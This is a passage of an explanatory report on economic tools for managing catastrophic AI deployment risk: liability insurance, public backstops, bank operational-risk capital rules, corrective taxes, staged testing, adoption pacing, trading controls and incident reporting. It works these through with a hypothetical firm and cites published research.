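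Some research supports the focus on catastrophes. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against serious pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seemed to make them more careful. There is also some evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But Trout warns that under a negligence rule a monopoly insurer could gain by keeping safety standards low, because its customers could then more easily show that they had met them; strict liability removes this incentive.

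Price is a more immediate obstacle. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered, and only for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 6%, full cover for the $5 billion disaster would cost $300 million a year, twelve times the expected loss without the safeguard. Large AI developers could pay these prices, and a mutual would return any surplus to them. For most deployers, requiring insurance at these prices would effectively ban deployment.

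Trout's proposal leaves out deployers, and Trout considers a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million much less useful. The arithmetic supports this view of the broad mandate, since with $100 million of cover the hypothetical firm and its insurer would together have $300 million at stake, and the safeguard would save them only $1.35 million a year. But insuring the developer doesn't help if only the deployer can install the safeguard. Large deployers may need their own mandate, covering the few uses of AI that could do billions of dollars of harm.

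#### Two models of AI insurance

Two technical papers from 2026 examine how insurance for AI users might work. Neither uses real insurance claims.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of 300 firms for 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. By the end, 84% of the firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it wasn't, and an average of 1.3 firms had gone bankrupt, compared with 4.3 without insurance. The simulation held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so it can't show whether insured firms would become more or less careful. It also focused more on losses to the firms themselves than on harm to third parties. Higher adoption is good for society only if the added systems are worth their full cost, including any such harm.

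*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* addresses the difficulty insurers have in observing how much care the insured takes. It proposes that they price each job using a log of the agent's actions and what the customer stands to lose. In a simulated set of customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The improvement is unsurprising, because the paper used its own rules to set the simulated losses.

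In a test on 1,000 recorded programming jobs, the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses fell by 72% when worrying logs triggered a review or a restricted test environment. More accurate premiums alone did not reduce these losses. But the score behind the method is only moderately good at spotting danger. In a separate check on 5,000 recorded jobs, it ranked a risky job above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also concludes that a fault shared by many customers would still require policy limits, reinsurance or public money.

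### Public money behind private insurance

Governments have often had to step in after a catastrophe that insurers did not foresee. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. In 2002, Congress created a federal programme to share insurers' terrorism losses.

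CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI before a disaster, but modelled on the nuclear scheme. Private insurers would pay first, then an industry-funded pool, and the government would cover only the remainder. CSIS cites an industry coalition's figures of about $500 million for the first layer and at least tens of billions for the second. At those sizes, the $5 billion disaster would cost taxpayers nothing.

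Congress would first collect data on AI incidents and define in advance which events count, to avoid disputes like the one over Merck's NotPetya claim. Firms that expect public help may take less care even if they never receive it, so CSIS is too optimistic in arguing that a backstop that is never needed would cost nothing. The second layer could also repeat the nuclear scheme's mistake of charging every company the same share regardless of its safeguards.

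Trout (2024) suggests setting fees that reflect each developer's risk. The government would regularly ask experts, including the developers, how likely various disasters were. It would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, people who expect others to be honest do best by being honest too. To remove the temptation to lie, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The method can reveal what experts believe, but they may all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened, and developers could still collude.

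### Capital for operational risk

Banks must hold capital to cover losses from their own failures, even without insurance. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners would lose before depositors and other lenders lost anything. Since 2004, the Basel Committee's international standards have required capital specifically for operational risk.

#### Why the Basel Committee gave up on banks' own models

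The 2004 standards let large banks calculate this capital with their own models. A bank had to estimate the yearly loss that it would exceed only once in 1,000 years. In 2016 the Committee proposed abolishing the method because the models were too complex and banks' results were not comparable.

Heavy-tailed losses make such estimates extremely unstable. Suppose a bank has ten losses above €1 million a year, and the chance that one of them exceeds x million is x^(−α). The single loss that it exceeds once in 1,000 years is then

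10,000^(1/α) million euros

After ten years, the bank has 100 losses it can use to estimate α. If the estimate is 1.1, its typical error is about 0.11. The bank needs to prepare for a loss of about €2 billion if α is 1.21, and about €11 billion if α is 0.99. Both figures fit the records reasonably well, and the bank would much prefer the lower one.

#### The formula and its multiplier

In 2017 the Committee replaced the models with one formula:

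capital = B × M, where M = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss ÷ B)^0.8)

B is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of business size based mainly on the bank's income, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. M is a multiplier based on the bank's operational losses over the past ten years, and it equals 1 if fifteen times the average yearly loss equals B.

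A bank with an income measure of €10 billion has a B of €1.47 billion. If it loses €98 million a year, its multiplier is 1 and it needs €1.47 billion of capital. If better systems halve its losses, the multiplier eventually falls to 0.83 and the bank needs €250 million less capital. If capital costs the bank 5% a year, the reduction saves it €12.5 million a year, on top of the €49 million it no longer loses.

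The Basel standards let each country fix the multiplier at 1 for all its banks. Capital then depends only on the size of the business, so the bank with better systems loses its €12.5 million reward and needs as much capital as a careless bank with the same income. Like the old nuclear fee, such a charge can discourage a firm from growing but gives it no reason to be safer.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the multiplier constant. Otherwise, a bank that has repaired its controls would go on paying for old failures for up to ten years, and past losses may come from a business it has since sold. The multiplier is also a weak incentive against tail risks, because it is the same with or without a safeguard until a disaster happens. If the same bank suffered a €5 billion disaster, its multiplier would rise to about 1.79 for ten years, at a total cost of about €580 million. With the odds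 in the running example, the safeguard would reduce that expected cost by only €2.6 million a year.

#### Rules in Britain and America

Britain will adopt the formula on 1 January 2027 with the multiplier fixed at 1, as the European Union has already done. Until then, British banks use the older methods, the simplest of which requires capital equal to 15% of average income. The Prudential Regulation Authority can also demand extra capital from a bank if it is concerned about the bank's controls. A bank with safer systems may therefore still need less capital, but only if its supervisor notices that they are safer.

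The United States has not yet adopted the Basel formula. Its largest banks still calculate operational-risk capital with their own models. They also calculate a simpler requirement with no separate charge for operational risk, and must meet whichever total is higher. In 2023 US regulators proposed the Basel formula with a minimum of 1 on its loss multiplier, so a bad loss record could have raised a bank's capital requirement but a good one could not have lowered it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said that a revised proposal would drop past losses from the calculation.

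### Capital charges outside banking

Some firms other than banks already face capital charges for operational risk. European insurers must hold capital based on their premiums and on what they expect to owe policyholders. Investment firms in Britain and the European Union must hold capital equal to 0.1% of their average daily trading in shares and bonds, partly to cover mistakes in processing orders. Both charges depend on the volume of business, so they would not fall if a firm installed a better safeguard.

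Shavell lists three reasons economists give for regulating banks' capital. Government deposit insurance often costs a bank the same however risky the bank is, depositors can't tell how risky their bank is, and one bank's failure may bring down others. The second and third reasons also apply to some deployers, because strangers can't charge a firm more for endangering them and a faulty model can harm many firms at once. Few deployers have anything like deposit insurance, although some may expect a government rescue.

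Capital is an expensive way to prepare for a single rare failure. The firm with $200 million would need another $1.13 billion to have enough at stake to buy the safeguard. Even at 1% a year, holding that money would cost more than $11 million, which exceeds the $10 million the firm saves by automating. A fair insurance premium would be $2.5 million, because an insurer can use the same capital to back many firms, provided they don't all fail together. A capital requirement therefore makes more sense for companies that are already rich, or for the insurers of the rest.

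Supervisors could again reward safer systems by lowering a firm's capital requirement once it proves it has a safeguard, without waiting for ten years of loss data. At a 5% cost of capital, they would have to lower the requirement by $120 million to offset the cost of a $6 million safeguard. Bank supervisors already have staff who could check that the safeguard exists and works. Most retailers and hospital groups have no comparable supervisor, so someone would have to create one or license private inspectors.

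## Taxes, testing and safety rules before deployment

If supervisors can confirm that a safeguard works, they can lower the capital requirement for banks that use it. The government could also tax firms that go without it, or forbid them to switch on their systems until they have it. The tax and the ban would both take effect before a system harmed anyone, while a lawsuit can only follow a disaster, and the firm may be unable to pay for the damage.

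### When lawsuits come too late

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

The strongest reason to regulate the firm with $200 million is that a court could collect only 4% of a $5 billion loss from it. The firm may also avoid a lawsuit if the harm is purely financial, or if victims such as rejected borrowers never learn that software made a mistake.

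A firm understands its own system and costs better than a regulator does, which usually favours liability over regulation before deployment. That advantage is smaller for tail risks. Managers know whether the safeguard is in place, but they can learn almost nothing about the odds of failure from ten years without one, and a regulator with records from hundreds of firms might estimate those odds better.

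Liability also costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after a failure, while inspectors have to visit every firm. Suppose a disaster leads to $100 million in legal costs and an inspection costs $200,000 a year. Legal costs for a firm with the safeguard average $50,000 a year. The extra $150,000 for inspection is worth paying to secure a safeguard that prevents $22.5 million of expected harm. If the worst possible failure cost only $5 million, the same safeguard would prevent $22,500 of expected harm, and lawsuits alone would be enough.

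Shavell (1984) formalizes the argument in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* and finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. Suppose the law requires the safeguard, and a firm's engineers know of another fix that costs $1 million a year and would halve the remaining risk. An official who has never heard of the fix can't require it. A fully liable firm with $10 billion would adopt it to save $1.25 million a year. The firm with $200 million would save only $50,000, so it would do no more than the law required.

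### A tax on expected harm

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges a firm for the harm it imposes on others. The tax on the $4.8 billion that the hypothetical firm could not pay after a disaster would be $24 million a year without the safeguard and $2.4 million with it. Unlike punitive damages, the tax doesn't depend on a smaller failure happening first, and the firm can pay it each year out of its savings from automation.

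A uniform tax, such as a fixed charge for every automated decision, would be simpler, but it works much less well.

| Yearly tax | Value to the firm without the safeguard ($ million) | Value to the firm with it ($ million) | What the firm does | Value to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9.0 | +3.9 | Automates without the safeguard | −15 |
| $2.4 million for everyone | +6.6 | +1.5 | Automates without the safeguard | −15 |
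| $24 million for everyone | −15.0 | −20.1 | Doesn't automate | 0 |
| $24 million without the safeguard, $2.4 million with it | −15.0 | +1.5 | Automates with the safeguard | +1.5 |

A uniform tax is the same whether or not the firm automates with the safeguard, so leaving the safeguard out is always $5.1 million more profitable. The tax can stop the firm from automating, but it can't make a firm that automates add the safeguard.

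The better tax requires the government to estimate the odds of failure and check whether each firm has the safeguard. The estimate can be fairly rough. If officials misjudge the risk with and without the safeguard by the same factor, the tax still works as long as they put the unprotected chance of failure between about 1 in 840 and 1 in 125. Victims would get nothing from the tax unless the government set the money aside for them. If 2,000 protected firms paid it, they would contribute $4.8 billion a year, enough to cover what the one firm that fails in an average year could not pay.

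Officials would need less information to require the safeguard by law, because they would only have to know that it prevents more harm than it costs. But a firm that saves only $7 million by automating would still do so, gaining $0.9 million a year at a net cost to society of $1.5 million. Adding the uniform $2.4 million tax would stop that firm without stopping the one that saves $10 million. A uniform tax is therefore useful once another rule requires the safeguard.

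### Testing before release

Charging for harm works less well when a company and its regulator disagree about how likely the harm is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that can release an AI system to everyone or try it on a limited group first. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic the developer is. Making the developer pay after harm occurs doesn't deter it enough, because the developer doesn't expect to have to pay.

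A larger test is more likely to reveal any harm, but it exposes more people to it. If κ users are enough to reveal the harm for certain, a test on n users reveals it with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. When a system is too risky to release untested, the best test size, up to a maximum of κ, is

n = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α))

where N is the population and Λ is the future benefit of the information, per person, divided by the cost of testing on one more person. If α is one half, doubling Λ makes the best test four times as large. An optimistic developer overrates the benefit and ignores most of the cost to outsiders, so it tests on too many people.

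Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the test, then use the results to either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society even when the developer has limited liability. Approval improves on taxes only by getting the size of the test right, because a tax that takes all the revenue from a harmful system would also keep it off the market. The model also judges outcomes by the regulator's own beliefs, so it rules out the possibility that the regulator overestimates the risks.

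In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that requiring regulatory approval was not enough and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability. In that model, the developer chose how novel to make its system, and the need for approval didn't stop it from designing something too risky. The 2026 version starts with a finished system, so it leaves out the design choice. Real developers choose both what to design and whether to release it, which is a good reason to keep liability even where a regulator approves releases.

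A limited release also makes it easier for a small firm to pay for the harm it causes. If the hypothetical system handled only 4% of its usual decisions during a test, and the loss shrank in proportion, a disaster would cost $200 million, which the firm could pay in full. However, a short test would probably miss a fault with a 1-in-200 chance of appearing each year, unless the testers deliberately tried to trigger it.

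### Whether to slow adoption

Tests take time, and so does learning from experience. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. They assume that any harm comes to light with time, however many sectors use the technology, and that some sectors could not then switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate yearly gain exceeds

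μ × λ × η × (the long-run loss from being unable to switch back)

where μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, λ the yearly rate at which a harmful technology reveals itself, and η the chance that the sector can't switch back. In their numerical example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 1 in 200 a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would be down to 8.4% and the yearly risk to about 1 in 475. The least harmful sectors should therefore adopt first, and full adoption should take about 40 years.

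If the technology makes output grow by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage grows along with the technology's power. This result depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. Sectors that can't switch back suffer damage forever, so at a 4% discount rate, each dollar of yearly net damage counts as $71 with the slower growth and $500 with the faster growth. At a 6% discount rate, the $500 would fall to $45.

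Waiting also provides much less information about rarer disasters. If a harmful technology took 200 years on average to cause a disaster, instead of 20, a decade without one would lower the estimated probability that a technology is harmful only from 20% to 19.2%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to others. A uniform tax slows every sector but doesn't change the order in which they adopt, so a sector with little to lose still adopts early even if it endangers everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait.

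#### Harms that only use reveals

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms come to light only when people use a technology. Suppose a system brings $10 million in benefits per period but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it does $40 million of damage per period. Using it for one period loses $4 million on average. If that period reveals whether the system is harmful, the regulator can stop it if it is and keep it if it isn't. The 65% chance of gaining another $10 million, worth $9 million today, adds $5.85 million on average, so the trial is worth $1.85 million overall.

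With benefits b, damage d and a discount factor δ, which is 0.9 here, a trial is worthwhile if the chance of harm is no more than

(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

or 39% in this example, compared with 25% if nobody could learn anything from the trial. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs it gives lead to a plus.) The case for faster adoption weakens if the technology is hard to remove, or if laboratories can find the harm.

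| How people discover the harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| In a laboratory, or by waiting | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists need not change |

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms are widespread enough to show up quickly. But Gans's argument is weaker for tail risks because it assumes that one period of full use will reveal any harm, whereas a year of using the hypothetical system has a 99.5% chance of revealing none. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, which is close to what Guerreiro and colleagues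 propose.

### Limits on automated trading

Financial regulators already impose safety rules on automated decisions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule in 2010, when some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges without any checks. The rule requires brokers' systems to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to have the wrong price or size. This approach suits tail risks because officials don't have to know what might go wrong or how likely it is.

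Firms do have to set limits low enough to catch mistaken orders. In 2016 the SEC penalized Merrill Lynch over controls that included a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. Knight Capital's trading losses came about a year after the SEC's market access rule took effect.

A British case shows the difference between controls that block an order and controls that only warn about it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. UK regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

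Such cases can't show how many failures the rules prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news. Nobody seems to have published a count of losses from runaway orders before and after the 2010 rule. McLemore and Mihov found evidence that strong controls help, but their sample included only 17 banks.

The evidence from workplace safety is better. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied inspections that California's safety regulator had assigned at random, and reported in 2012 that inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar uninspected ones. Inspections can make firms more careful, although tail losses, unlike injuries, are too rare for managers to notice.

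### Guidance on banks' models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. They told banks to keep a list of their models, test them before use, monitor them afterwards and have people who did not build them challenge the results. The guidance resembles the testing scheme of Guerreiro and colleagues, except that the bank itself decides whether to use the model.

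US bank regulators revised their model-risk guidance in 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore gives banks no specific standard for letting an AI agent approve loans, although supervisors can still object to unsafe practices. Britain's model-risk principles, in force since May 2024, define a model broadly enough to include AI, but they apply only to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models.

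Both sets of guidance mainly protect banks from their own models. A reviewer might confirm that a lending model predicts defaults well without asking how much it harms people it wrongly rejects. There is little public evidence on whether the guidance has reduced losses, because banks don't publish the faults their reviewers find.

### Reports of failures and near misses

CSIS proposes that the US government collect reports of AI incidents in a database modelled on one for aviation and housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It considers this the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on, because insurers need to know how often failures happen and how much they cost.

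Suppose 1,000 firms run systems like the hypothetical one, half of them with the safeguard, and their failures are independent. In ten years the regulator could expect 25 disasters among the unprotected firms and two or three among the protected ones. That would be strong evidence that the safeguard works, and no single firm could gather it in centuries. But the regulator would also have to know how many firms had the safeguard and never failed, because a list of incidents alone shows how bad failures are but not how likely.

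Near misses would provide evidence sooner than accidents do. Pilots report theirs in confidence, and US regulators generally don't penalize them for honest mistakes they report promptly. AI firms would need similar protection, including from lawsuits. Too much secrecy would keep customers from learning which systems are dangerous, so the government might publish patterns in the reports without naming the firms.

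Catalini and colleagues want governments to support shared tools and data for checking AI, which firms underinvest in. An incident database is a good example, and some of the revenue from a corrective tax could pay for it.

### How safety rules can fail

Regulators may not know which safeguards to require. Gans describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set targets, such as a low accident rate, and firms would have to hire licensed private regulators to work out how to meet those targets. The government would judge the private regulators by results. That could work for common accidents, but a private regulator that checked nothing could have a perfect record on tail risks for decades.

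Rules also go out of date. CSIS argues that comprehensive federal rules have often been politically impossible or outdated by the time they became law. If a rule specifically required the hypothetical safeguard and a software update made that safeguard useless, a firm could still comply without being protected. If an equally good safeguard became available for $3 million, the firm would still have to buy the original for $6 million. A tax based on the actual risk would avoid both problems, but officials would have to re-estimate the risk after every major update. Limits on total losses go out of date more slowly because they apply to whatever software is making the decisions.

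Rules can also lead firms to do no more than comply. If following the rules protected a firm from lawsuits, even the firm with $10 billion would have no reason to spend $1 million on the extra fix its engineers had found. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that high compliance costs could stifle innovation and that dominant firms may shape rules to suit themselves. An established firm might welcome a $6 million requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford, even if the safeguard no longer worked.
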